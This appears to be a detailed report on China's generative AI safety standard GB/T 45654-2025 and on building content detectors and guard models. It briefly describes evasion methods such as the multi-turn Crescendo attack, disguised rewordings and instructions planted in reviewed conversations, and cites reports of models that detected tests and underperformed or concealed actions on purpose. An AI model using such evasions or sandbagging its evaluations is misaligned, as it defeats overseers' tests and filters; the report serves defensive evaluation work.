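The eight risks in the top row repeat the prohibited content in Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost word for word. Article 4 covers discrimination separately and only requires effective measures against it. The test does not make this distinction, so an answer that demeans an occupation counts against the model as much as one that calls for the overthrow of the government.

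Four of the five groups end with a catch-all, such as "other types of discriminatory content". Providers have to write their own procedures and criteria for recognising each risk, so two companies could grade the same answer differently.

### The keyword library and the question banks

Before the test, the provider prepares a keyword library, a list of at least 10,000 words and phrases that trigger a check. It also prepares three question banks, with at least 2,000 content questions, 500 questions the model must refuse and 500 it must answer. The provider must update the library every week and the question banks every month. The banks must cover every language and medium that the service supports. The provider also builds a classifier, a machine learning model that sorts text into categories, to cover all 31 risks.

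The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords and 1,130 of the 2,000 content questions. The provider decides what the rest are about. It also decides how hard every question is, because the standard sets no level of difficulty. A bank of blunt requests for propaganda would be easier to pass than one that disguises the same requests as fiction or history homework.

The questions that a model must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Many of the questions it must refuse concern the same subjects, so a model will fail if it refuses everything about Chinese politics or if it answers everything. The provider of a specialised model may leave out subjects that the model doesn't deal with, but should then cover them in the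 bank of questions to refuse.

### The pass marks

For the content test, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and people judge the answers. In another check of at least 1,000 questions, the answers are checked with software such as a keyword search or a classifier. The qualified rate, meaning the share of answers with none of the 31 risks, must be at least 90% in both checks.

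For refusals, people check at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and may refuse at most 5% of those it should answer. A refusal contains no listed risk, so a model that refused every question would score 100% on the content test but far exceed the 5% limit.

The required pass rates for training data are higher. At least 96% of it must be free of illegal and harmful information when people check 4,000 or more items of each type, and at least 98% when software checks a tenth or more of the data.

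The content mark is an overall average, so a model can pass while failing completely on one subject. Suppose the banks have the minimum number of questions, and a model produces separatist propaganda every time a question invites it but makes no other mistakes. Separatism accounts for 50 of the 2,000 content questions, so the model's qualified rate is 97.5%. Separatism also accounts for 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse, so its refusal rate is 96%. The model would pass the content test and usually the refusal test. A separate pass mark for each risk would catch this failure, but the standard doesn't set one.

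The software check has a different weakness, because the standard requires the classifier to cover all the risks but doesn't require it to be accurate. Suppose 15% of a model's answers contain a listed risk. A classifier that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean answers would flag just under 10% of all answers, so the model would pass. Human judges should notice the risky answers that the classifier misses, which makes the manual check more important.

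### Why a filter cannot raise the score

SAMR defines "model-generated content" in a note as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. The 90% mark applies to this raw output, so a forbidden answer still counts against the model even if the provider's filter blocks it before the user sees it. A refusal learned in training counts in the model's favour because it is also raw output.

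The refusal marks also refer to the model, not the service. However, the note defines content and does not mention refusals, so it is less clear whether an assessor could accept a filter's stock reply as a refusal.

This rule makes providers work on the model's training instead of relying on a long list of banned words to block an unsafe model's answers. The test is also looser than the law. A model can pass after giving forbidden answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions, although Article 4 prohibits each of those answers if it reaches the public. The filter has to catch them. If it caught 95 of the 100, five would still get through, and the standard has no measure for such failures.

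One part of the assessment examines the finished service. To check intellectual property protection, the assessor opens the user interface, enters test questions and judges whether the service deals effectively with the risk of infringement. A filter can help with this, for example by blocking requests for pictures of Ultraman. The standard sets no number of questions or pass mark for this check.

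### What the standard requires around the model

Providers must use keywords, classifiers or other means to check what users enter, and must monitor inputs for attacks. They must also publish a rule for suspending users who enter illegal or harmful information several times in a row or a certain number of times in a day.

The service must have monitoring staff in proportion to its size. Their listed duties include tracking national policy and analysing complaints from third parties. This work is closer to keeping the rules up to date than to reading answers before release. The assessor interviews the staff to check whether they understand their work and can do it. If regular monitoring reveals a safety problem, the provider must deal with it promptly and improve the model through further training.

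The standard expressly requires a check on generated content only for models that run on a user's device, such as a phone. The device must have a security module that reviews the output with a keyword library or similar technology and keeps logs. The module must allow the logs to be uploaded or exported. When the device is online, the provider must regularly update the keywords and related settings. This special rule probably exists because a provider can't review answers on its own servers if they never leave the device.

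The standard has no matching clause for ordinary online services. Their duty to review output comes from the 2023 deep synthesis rules, so a provider that reads only the standard could miss it. Even on devices, the assessor checks whether the module exists and has the required functions, but does not measure how many forbidden answers it catches.

### What changed from the 2024 document

Providers already had a similar set of tests in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. It has the same 31 risks and the same pass marks. The table compares the clauses that matter most for checking output.

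| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Content tests | Three, judged by people, keywords and a classifier; 90% in each (9.3) | Two, judged by people and by software; 90% in each (5.2, B.2.2.2) |
| Refusal tests | 95% and 5%, as requirements (9.4) | 95% and 5%, in a reference appendix (B.2.2.2) |
| Languages and media | No rule for the question banks (8.2, 8.3) | Banks must cover all that the service supports (B.1.2, B.1.3) |
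| User input | Test it in all conversations, to guide the model towards "positive" content (6b) | Detect illegal and harmful input; no duty to steer the model (6.5) |
| Suspending users | After three violations in a row or five in a day (7g) | Provider chooses the number and publishes it (6.5) |
| Output on devices | No clause | Review with keywords or similar technology, and keep logs (6.7) |
| Accuracy | Technical measures, no pass mark (6c) | The same (5.2) |
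| Result | Report with an overall conclusion (9.1) | Each item compliant or not; no overall conclusion (Appendix B) |

The rule for devices is the main addition on output checks. Neither document requires online services to have an output filter or includes a measure of how well one works. Dropping the separate keyword test makes little difference, since a keyword search finds only the words on its list and was the easiest test to pass.

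The refusal marks have somewhat less formal weight now that they are in an appendix "for reference", along with the sizes of the library and banks. The 90% mark stayed in the main text. An assessor who follows the appendix will still fail the model's output if it misses either refusal mark, because the output must meet all the expected results for that item.

The older document was more explicit about what happens after a failure. TC260 let a provider report that it did not conform to a clause, explain why, and either show that another measure was equally effective or set out a plan for meeting the requirement. The overall conclusion was then that the service "partially" met the requirements. If the provider did the assessment itself, at least three responsible people had to sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts,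 which makes it harder for managers to blame a false report on the engineers.

### Where hallucination enters

In the content test, a false answer counts against the model only if it is "false and harmful information", which is a listed risk for every service, or if the model powers a service with high safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information, automatic control or critical infrastructure. For these services, the standard also lists as risks content that is grossly inconsistent with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and content that contains no gross error but does not help the user.

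The campus that a general-purpose chat app invented for Liang would probably not count. A test that measures accuracy by mainstream opinion could also fail a correct but unfamiliar finding and pass a popular misconception.

Even where inaccuracy counts, it has little effect on the score. A bank of 2,000 questions must include only 20 on each of the two risks for sensitive services. A medical model that got all 40 badly wrong would lose two percentage points and could still pass.

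A separate clause on accuracy requires providers of all services to use technical measures to make answers respond better to what users mean, bring them closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream opinion, and reduce errors. The assessor checks the technical documents for such measures and does not count errors. This matches the "effective measures" in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. A provider could satisfy the clause by describing a retrieval system like the one in Liang's case.

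The limit on refusals may encourage guessing, like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The model must be able to answer everything except extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. The standard does not define a refusal, so an assessor could count "I don't know" as one.

### How much a sample of 1,000 can show

A test of 1,000 questions estimates how the model would do on all questions of the same kind. If the true qualified rate is $p$ and the sample has $n$ independent questions, 95% of samples will give a result within about

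$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of $p$. For a true rate of 90% and 1,000 questions, this comes to 1.9 percentage points, so the same model could score 88.1% on one sample and 91.9% on another. A model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes a single check only about half the time.

The test is fairly good at stopping models that are clearly below the 90% threshold. A model that gives qualified answers 88% of the time has roughly a 3% chance of passing a single manual check, and it must also pass the software check. But the standard does not limit the number of attempts, and over ten independent samples the same model would have roughly a one in four chance of passing the manual check at least once. A provider that wanted to be 95% sure that its model's true rate was at least 90% would need about 916 qualified answers in 1,000, rather than the 900 needed to pass.

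The refusal tests are less precise because they require only 300 questions. If a model's true refusal rate is 95%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should refuse passes about one time in ten.

These margins cover only the chance involved in which questions are drawn. A larger sample would not correct mistakes by the judges or a bank that is too easy. If the bank has just 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 covers half of it and shows fairly exactly how the model does on that bank, but the result is useful only to the extent that the bank resembles what people actually ask.

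### Risky questions and ordinary traffic

Most people don't ask a chat service to incite separatism. They want help with an email or a recipe. The test questions are there to bring out the 31 risks, so a model that fails 10% of them will not produce forbidden content in 10% of its daily answers. The share of all answers that break the rules is

$$v = s f_r + (1-s) f_o$$

where $s$ is the share of requests that are risky, $f_r$ is the failure rate on those requests and $f_o$ is the failure rate on ordinary ones. The content test estimates only $f_r$, and only for the kinds of risky request in the bank.

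Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, and its model gives forbidden answers to 10% of risky requests and to one ordinary request in 100,000. If one request in 1,000 is risky, the model produces about 1,100 forbidden answers a day. If one in 100 is risky, it produces about 10,100. The model's test score is the same in both cases, but the filter has about nine times as many forbidden answers to catch in the second.

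People who want forbidden content try different wordings and repeat whatever works, so their success rate can be much higher than the failure rate in the test. Some spread the request over a long conversation, as in the Crescendo attack, but the standard counts questions and does not require tests with several turns. To learn what requests its filter will receive, a provider needs samples of real traffic as well as a question bank.

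Training can widen the gap between how a model performs in the test and how it performs in use. SAMR suggests that one way to make a model safer is to build a bank of questions that cause it to give risky answers, train the model on them and then test it again. This is sensible, but nothing in the standard keeps the training questions out of the official test. A model trained on the test questions would score better on them than on new ones.

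### A recommended standard with regulatory weight

The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, so a provider does not break the law simply by missing the 90% mark. But the standard's introduction links it to the filing, testing and evaluation of services that could influence or mobilise the public, and regulators can use it as a reference. A provider that needs to complete its filing therefore has a strong reason to meet the marks.

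The 2024 document, TC260-003, had even less formal authority, but companies followed it. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that it was neither legally enforceable nor a national standard. But regulators supported it and used it to assess services, and it was the only reasonably detailed guide to the assessment that the Interim Measures require. Its replacement is a national standard and has the same practical use.

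The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is less sure how much the standard can achieve. The introduction to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), completed in May 2026, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. The introduction presents the April 2025 text as final and mentions no revision.

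This doubt seems most justified for what happens after launch. A regulator can hold up a filing until the provider submits good test results, but it can less easily tell whether a company updates its keywords every week. After an "important" update to the model, the provider must organise a new assessment itself. The standard does not define "important", and a company that releases a new version every few weeks has a reason to call most of them minor.

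### The 2026 framework on unreliable output

TC260 also publishes a broader framework on AI risks, which it has revised every year since 2024. It released the third version on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is advisory and does not replace the tests in the standard.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists hallucination first among model risks. It explains that models use limited data to approximate a complex world and that statistical judgements cannot be absolutely reliable. Their output may contradict the facts, be entirely made up or depart from the context given. The framework thus treats some unreliability as a property of the technology, much as the Hangzhou court did when it declined to hold a provider strictly liable. It lists false information about individuals as a separate risk because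 it can harm them.

The same chapter says that the safety mechanisms of closed models are hard for outsiders to audit, and that users of open models may be able to remove the safeguards. The framework also cites reports of models that recognised a test environment and then performed worse on purpose or concealed their actions to get a better result. If a model can tell test questions from real ones, even a well-designed question bank may give a misleading score.

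Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says regulators can use the framework as a yardstick even though it is not binding. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he adds that companies can earn users' trust by following it.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that safety guardrails lack regular professional testing and that this gap urgently needs filling. Guardrails include the filters for which GB/T 45654-2025 sets no pass mark.

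## Building detectors for prohibited content

Software cannot directly apply a rule as broad as the ban on inciting subversion in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Before building a detector, a provider has to decide which sentences count as incitement, then collect and label examples of incitement and of harmless sentences that look similar. It then chooses a word list, a classifier, a guard model or a combination of them.

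### Turning a rule into a category

To be usable, a category of prohibited content needs a yes-or-no test and examples of text that meets it and text that doesn't. For subversion, the test might be whether the text urges people to overthrow the present political system. A slogan calling for an uprising meets this test, but a textbook account of the 1911 Revolution, which ended the Qing dynasty, does not. An essay that praises the revolutionaries of 1911 and ends with "now it is our turn" is borderline, so the provider should decide how to label it before annotators start work.

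Written detail makes a large difference to the result. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave general-purpose models different amounts of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and had them judge posts. With only the category names and short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and improved the F1 score by up to 25%. F1 is a common measure of detectors that combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are violations, with recall $R$, the share of violations caught:

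$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Bluesky's policy and the added rules come to about 3,000 words, and Meta's policy to about 26,000.

The categories also have to be distinct. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) followed four principles when designing categories to test a detector. Neighbouring categories must not overlap, categories must differ by type of harm rather than severity, names must describe concrete actions rather than legal abstractions, and each group must contain at least two categories so that the designers can contrast them. Legal lists often break these principles. For example, a call for a province to secede fits both "separatism" and "endangering national security" in Article 4. A provider can handle this overlap by writing several narrow tests and recording which legal categories each one applies to.

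*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) sorts test requests into four levels: clearly harmless, grey but harmless, grey but harmful, and clearly harmful. The two grey levels are the most useful to someone building a detector, since almost any detector can tell clearly harmless requests from clearly harmful ones.

### Collecting examples

Prohibited text is rare in ordinary traffic. Majumdar and colleagues found that only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts broke the rules, so labelling random samples would mostly produce harmless examples. Detector developers therefore search for violations or create examples themselves.

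Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, used both collected and generated text to train and test a Chinese detector whose 5 groups and 31 categories match the layout of the national standard. They chose 20 keywords for each category, had a language model expand each list to about 80, and used the keywords to collect about 480,000 texts from Weibo, X and Quora. A model without built-in safety limits turned a selection of these texts into user requests. The team also obtained 46,742 real prompts from live services and used most of them as seeds for 109,312 rewritten versions, which hid the meaning behind similar-sounding characters, cultural allusions, irony or nested phrasing. With material from other datasets, this produced 405,007 training samples and 51,745 test samples.

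Prohibited answers for training a detector are harder to collect than prohibited questions, because models trained for safety rarely write them. The Qwen team at Alibaba generated them with base models, and another Alibaba group used models with their safety training removed. The detector therefore learns from the answers of models other than the one it will check, and that model's prohibited answers may read differently.

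A detector also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise it may learn to treat a word such as "make" as dangerous because so many requests for weapons contain it. The Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". Calvi and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless sentences so that they violated one category but not a neighbouring one. Adding 4.4 million samples made this way raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on categories that the detector was not trained on.

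### Measuring agreement and settling disputes

If two people apply the same policy to the same text and disagree, the policy may be unclear or the case may be a matter of opinion. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when violations are rare. Two annotators who each flag 3% of texts at random will agree about 94% of the time, nearly always by both leaving a text alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

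$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random annotators would score about 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

Majumdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81 in labelling their 4,000 posts, with a third person settling disputes. Kappa was only 0.27 when two of them looked at posts on which two models had disagreed and judged which model had decided better. That task differs from labelling a post safe or unsafe, but the drop suggests that people often disagree about the cases on which detectors disagree. More training data won't settle these cases unless the provider first decides how it wants them labelled.

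Because human labels are expensive, most builders now use language models as annotators. Yu and colleagues took a majority vote of four Chinese models and let a fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, break ties. Ovalle and colleagues found that a similar jury agreed with the majority of three people on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. A detector trained on that jury's labels for answers would therefore learn from data in which about one in six labels differs from the human majority's.

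A builder can also remove disputed examples from the training data. Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes removing the samples, about 10% of the data, whose new label contradicted the original one. This gives the detector a clearer pattern to learn but removes borderline examples, where the detector most needs guidance. Qwen3Guard instead keeps such cases and gives them their own label.

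### Keyword and pattern matching

Suppose a user asks a Chinese chat service how the 1911 Revolution overthrew the Qing dynasty. The model correctly answers that soldiers mutinied in Wuchang and that one province after another declared independence from the court. The question is harmless, but a keyword library might contain "overthrew" and "declared independence".

A keyword filter compares the text with every entry in the library. Even with the 10,000 entries the Chinese standard calls for, one pass takes a tiny fraction of a second on an ordinary processor. Staff can add a word within minutes of a news event, and anyone can see exactly why the filter acted. Pattern matching extends the method to strings with a fixed form, such as identity card or phone numbers.

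If the library contains "overthrow" on its own, the filter blocks the history lesson. A combination rule is more selective and might act only when "overthrow" appears within ten words of "government" or "the Party". The answer would then pass, unless the model wrote "the Qing government". Exceptions reduce such false alarms, but each one gives people another way around the rule. If the provider added an exception for "Qing", a critic could use the Qing court as a stand-in for the present leadership, a type of allusion that Yu and colleagues deliberately put in their training data.

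Keyword filters also miss paraphrases, so an answer that explains how to organise an uprising without using any listed word would pass. A keyword match is better evidence that a text needs checking than that it breaks a rule, unless the matched string is forbidden in every context.

### Classifiers that return a score

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. It is not given the written policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Mistral, a French AI company, offers a typical classifier service that returns a raw score for each of a fixed set of categories.

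The classifier that Ovalle and colleagues built, Iris Content Guard, shows how such a score comes about. It reads the conversation once and turns it into a list of numbers, $h$, that represents the text in context. For each of 14 categories it then computes

$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. The result lies between 0 and 1, and by default the system flags a text if any of the 14 scores reaches 0.5. It writes no text, which keeps it cheap. The builders started from a language model with 32 layers and kept only the first 18, because a simple test found that signs of a violation were easier to read at layer 18 than at the end.

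The history lesson's score depends on the training examples. If nearly every training text about overthrowing a government was a call to revolt, the lesson might score 0.6 and the filter would block it. If the examples also included a few thousand history lessons labelled as harmless, the lesson might score 0.1. Classifiers therefore typically err by treating a topic as a violation. In its builders' test, which deliberately includes borderline cases, Iris Content Guard flagged 11.6% of harmless requests and 5.8% of harmless answers at its default threshold. Correcting such an error usually means labelling new examples and retraining, which takes much longer than editing a word list.

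### Guard models that read the conversation

A guard model is a language model that receives instructions, a policy and a conversation, and writes a verdict. *LPG* (2026) describes one that uses a numbered list of rules. It first identifies what the user is asking for, even if the request is disguised as role-play, then picks out the relevant rules and decides whether the conversation breaks them. Its verdict is "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules, so a reviewer can check the decision against the policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) instructs its guard to judge the text against each rule independently of the others.

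If a rule forbids calls to overthrow the present system but allows accounts of past revolutions, a good guard model would allow a history lesson about a revolution. It could also flag an essay that uses the Qing court to stand in for today's government, which a keyword list could not do reliably.

However, a guard can misapply even a clear rule. *BabelSafe* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant category and rule for each query. The model scored an F1 of 0.85 on the basic queries but flagged 27% of the harmless ones. Guard models also cost more to run, since they process the policy and often write out their reasoning. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens for each item it judged. The conversation under review can also contain instructions, which the guard might mistake for part of its task. To reduce that risk, Ovalle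 and colleagues gave general-purpose models the policy and the task in a separate system message and repeated the task alongside the conversation.

### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, one of the best documented Chinese guard models, under a licence that allows anyone to use it commercially. The team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) describes a generative version, which judges a complete prompt or answer, and a streaming version, which checks an answer as the model writes it. The generative version comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and supports 119 languages and dialects. Qwen says the same technology powers Alibaba Cloud's commercial guardrail service.

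For each answer, the generative version writes three short lines giving its safety rating (safe, controversial or unsafe), its category, and whether it is a refusal. The eight categories for answers are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. A ninth, for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, applies only to prompts.

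The team trained it on more than 1.19 million labelled samples, 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. About 59% of the samples concerned answers, and the rest concerned prompts. Several Qwen models labelled the data by vote, and their labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-checked set.

Few of these samples were marked controversial, so the team produced the middle label in a different way. It relied on the observation that changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples changes how a model treats borderline text. The procedure had four steps:

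1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A with differently skewed mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one becomes strict and the other lenient.
3. Have both models label half B, and mark a sample as controversial where they conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

Training the models on one half of the data and having them label the other half prevents them from repeating memorised labels. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct remaining errors in the labels. The "controversial" label means that two differently trained models disagreed about an answer, though people would not always disagree about it. A service can treat controversial answers as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

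On seven sets of English answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 83.9, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the best older guard model tested. On four sets of Chinese answers, the same Qwen3Guard model averaged 87.1, compared with 63.0 for the best older model. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 82.0 in English and 84.9 in Chinese, so the extra parameters improve the scores only a little.

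These averages slightly overstate the model's performance, because the team took the better of strict and loose mode for each set, whereas a real service has to pick one. In strict mode throughout, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 83.6 in English and 85.9 in Chinese. Much of the lead in Chinese comes from one of the four test sets, the team's own collection of politically sensitive answers, on which Qwen3Guard scored 90.4 in strict mode and no other model exceeded 46.5. Without that set, its lead over the next best model falls from 24 points to about 10. The other three sets are translations of English tests. The result still matters for a Chinese provider, since foreign guard models missed much of the political content that Chinese law treats most severely.

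Qwen3Guard's categories do not match Chinese law closely either. Its political category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, so an open call for separatism does not clearly belong there. Yu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on prompts sorted into the 31 Chinese categories. On violations of the Core Socialist Values, its F1 was 78.7 in strict mode but 44.1 in loose mode. The model evidently labels much of this material as controversial, so a service in China that chose loose mode would let that material through.

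The Qwen team also used the guard to train another model by rewarding answers that the guard judged safe. This matters in China because the national standard tests the model's raw output. When safety was the only goal, the model refused 96.6% of requests in a test made up mostly of harmful prompts. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 86.5% and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. This second model mostly answers harmful prompts safely instead of refusing them, which would help it in the Chinese content test but could make it fail the refusal test.

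### Fixed categories or a policy as text

Qwen3Guard learned its categories in training, and an operator can do little more than choose between strict and loose enforcement. This was the usual design until recently. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13 guard models released from 2023 to 2025, only two of which support custom categories. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a conclusion, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy.

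Pasting a new policy into a guard model with fixed categories works badly. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama Guard 4 on random Bluesky posts. Its F1 score rose from 0.14 with its own categories to 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, but the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training the model to recognise one set of harms apparently made it worse at applying a different policy.

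Models designed to read policies make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. The test is demanding, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would pass only 47% of the time. But a provider in China has to check for 31 risks. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its model working from the policy alone.

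Guard models are particularly weak at applying rules that have just changed. Alibaba-AAIG tested whether they would follow instructions that widened or narrowed an existing category of prohibited content. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 95% of the violations, but only 52% of its flags were correct. Alibaba's own YuFeng-XGuard caught 89%, and 65% of its flags were correct.

Policy-as-text models therefore suit rules that change often or have few examples, such as those in a regulator's new campaign. For a stable category with many examples, a trained classifier is usually cheaper and can be more accurate.

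### The strongest guard models of 2026

In 2026 developers brought the two designs closer together. YuFeng-XGuard, released in January, comes in versions with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. It has 28 built-in categories, and operators of the larger version can add or change categories in the prompt. The model's first output token is its verdict, and the token's probability serves as a score. The model writes an explanation only if the operator lets it continue, so a chat service can act on the first token and reserve explanations for human reviewers.

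Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August, turns a policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text promotes violence. It returns a score based on the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". It has 3 billion parameters, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. On the custom categories that Calvi and colleagues created, it scored an F1 of 91.3%, close to the 94.1% of the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard. It did much worse when Majumdar and colleagues gave it the whole Bluesky policy. It flagged 34% of random posts, and only 7% of the flagged posts were real violations. A provider using Shieldstral would do better to ask it narrow questions than to give it a long policy.

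In November, the AI company Reflection released Iris Content Guard, which uses fixed categories and doesn't produce a written verdict. Ovalle and colleagues compared it with seven other open models, setting each threshold so that the model flagged at most 5% of harmless items. The table shows some of the results, with compute in trillions of arithmetic operations per item.

| Model | Policy | Tokens written | Compute | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
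|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Learned in training | 0 | 9.8 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral | Text at run time | 1 | 19.9 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Learned in training | 12 | 27.4 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | Text at run time | 1,758 | 29.9 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model | Text at run time | 766 | 140.3 | 66.1% | 39.5% |

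The models that reason at length are poor at detecting harmful answers, largely because their scores cluster near 0 or 1. If a model scores both its correct and its mistaken flags near 1, raising the threshold enough to remove the mistaken ones also removes the correct ones. Qwen3.8-27B caught more harmful answers (57.2%) when told to reason less.

Of the detectors covered here, Iris Content Guard has the best published results for catching harmful answers in English at a low rate of false alarms. However, its builders designed the test around the policy they had trained it on, which gave it an advantage, and language models labeled the answers. It is of little use to a Chinese provider because its builders tested it only in English.

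CHILLGuard, released in June, is the strongest candidate for Chinese prompts. Its largest version scored an F1 of 89.8 on its builders' test across the 31 Chinese categories, against 77.4 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The evidence is weaker for answers, which are what an output filter has to judge. On three sets of answers translated into Chinese, CHILLGuard averaged 79.2, against 83.3 for the much older Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 scored only 28.0 on the Qwen team's Chinese political answers, so its higher average on the translated sets would be a poor reason to choose it.

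YuFeng-XGuard reports an average of 85.7 on seven sets of answers, ahead of Qwen3Guard's 83.6. That lead comes from one set, S-Eval, whose categories and data Alibaba-AAIG also used in training. On the other six, Qwen3Guard in loose mode is about one point ahead. No model is clearly best for Chinese answers, so a provider would have to compare the leading ones on labelled samples of its own traffic.

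### Chaining cheap and costly detectors

Running the most capable detector on every answer wastes money, because most answers are plainly harmless. Providers therefore run a cheap detector on everything and a more expensive one only on the items the first flags as suspicious. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select content, which an internal reasoning model then reviews against a detailed policy. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

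If the first detector costs $c_1$ per answer, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $f$ of the answers, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, of which 10,000 break the rules. It runs Iris Content Guard on every answer and Qwen3.8-27B on those the first stage flags, with the computation per answer and detection rates in the table. The first stage flags 9,320 of the violations and 499,500 harmless answers, about 5.1% of the total. The average computation is then $9.8 + 0.051 \times 140.3$, or about 17 trillion operations per answer, 88% less than the 140 trillion needed to run the larger model on every answer.

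The cost falls by a similar proportion if the second stage is a commercial model. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 judge 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, judging all 10 million answers would cost about $122,000 a day, and judging only those the first stage passed on would cost about $6,200.

The second stage can't recover the 680 violations that the first one missed. If it confirms 90% of the violations it receives and clears 88% of the harmless answers, close to Qwen3.8-27B's results on answers in the same test, the two stages together catch about 8,400 of the 10,000 violations and wrongly flag about 60,000 answers. False alarms should be fewer in practice, because ordinary answers are borderline less often than those in the test. Lowering the first stage's threshold so that it flags 10% of harmless answers would send another 430 violations to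 the second stage and raise the average computation to 24 trillion operations. A first stage should therefore be set to flag too much rather than too little.

For the same reason, a keyword library works poorly as the only filter before the next detector, because paraphrases without a listed word would never reach that detector. It works better alongside a small classifier, with the slower detector reading whatever either one flags. In the history lesson, the word "overthrew" would then trigger a second check instead of a block, and the guard model could release the answer. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier that came within 1.7 points of the best guard model's average F1 on prompts, with much less delay.

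### Images, audio and video

Text detectors can check the words in images and audio once they have been extracted. Optical character recognition extracts the words in a picture, such as a slogan on a banner, and speech recognition turns audio into a transcript. Errors in either step can hide a violation or make permitted content look like one. A transcript also leaves out tone, music and other sounds. If the policy covers these, for example by banning an instrumental version of a song or an imitation of someone's voice, checking for them requires an audio detector.

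Pictures without words need a detector trained on images, but training examples are scarce because a language model cannot generate unsafe images as it can unsafe text. Calvi and colleagues had 4.5 million image samples, about a tenth the size of their public text data, and partly made up the shortfall by using ordinary photographs as harmless examples. Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 83.8% on three image tests, compared with 77.6% for the next best model.

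A picture and its caption can also be harmless separately but abusive together, as when a photograph of an ethnic group appears above a caption about vermin. In their training data, Calvi and colleagues marked a picture and caption pair as unsafe if either part was unsafe. A detector trained on these labels does not learn to recognise harm that arises only from the combination.

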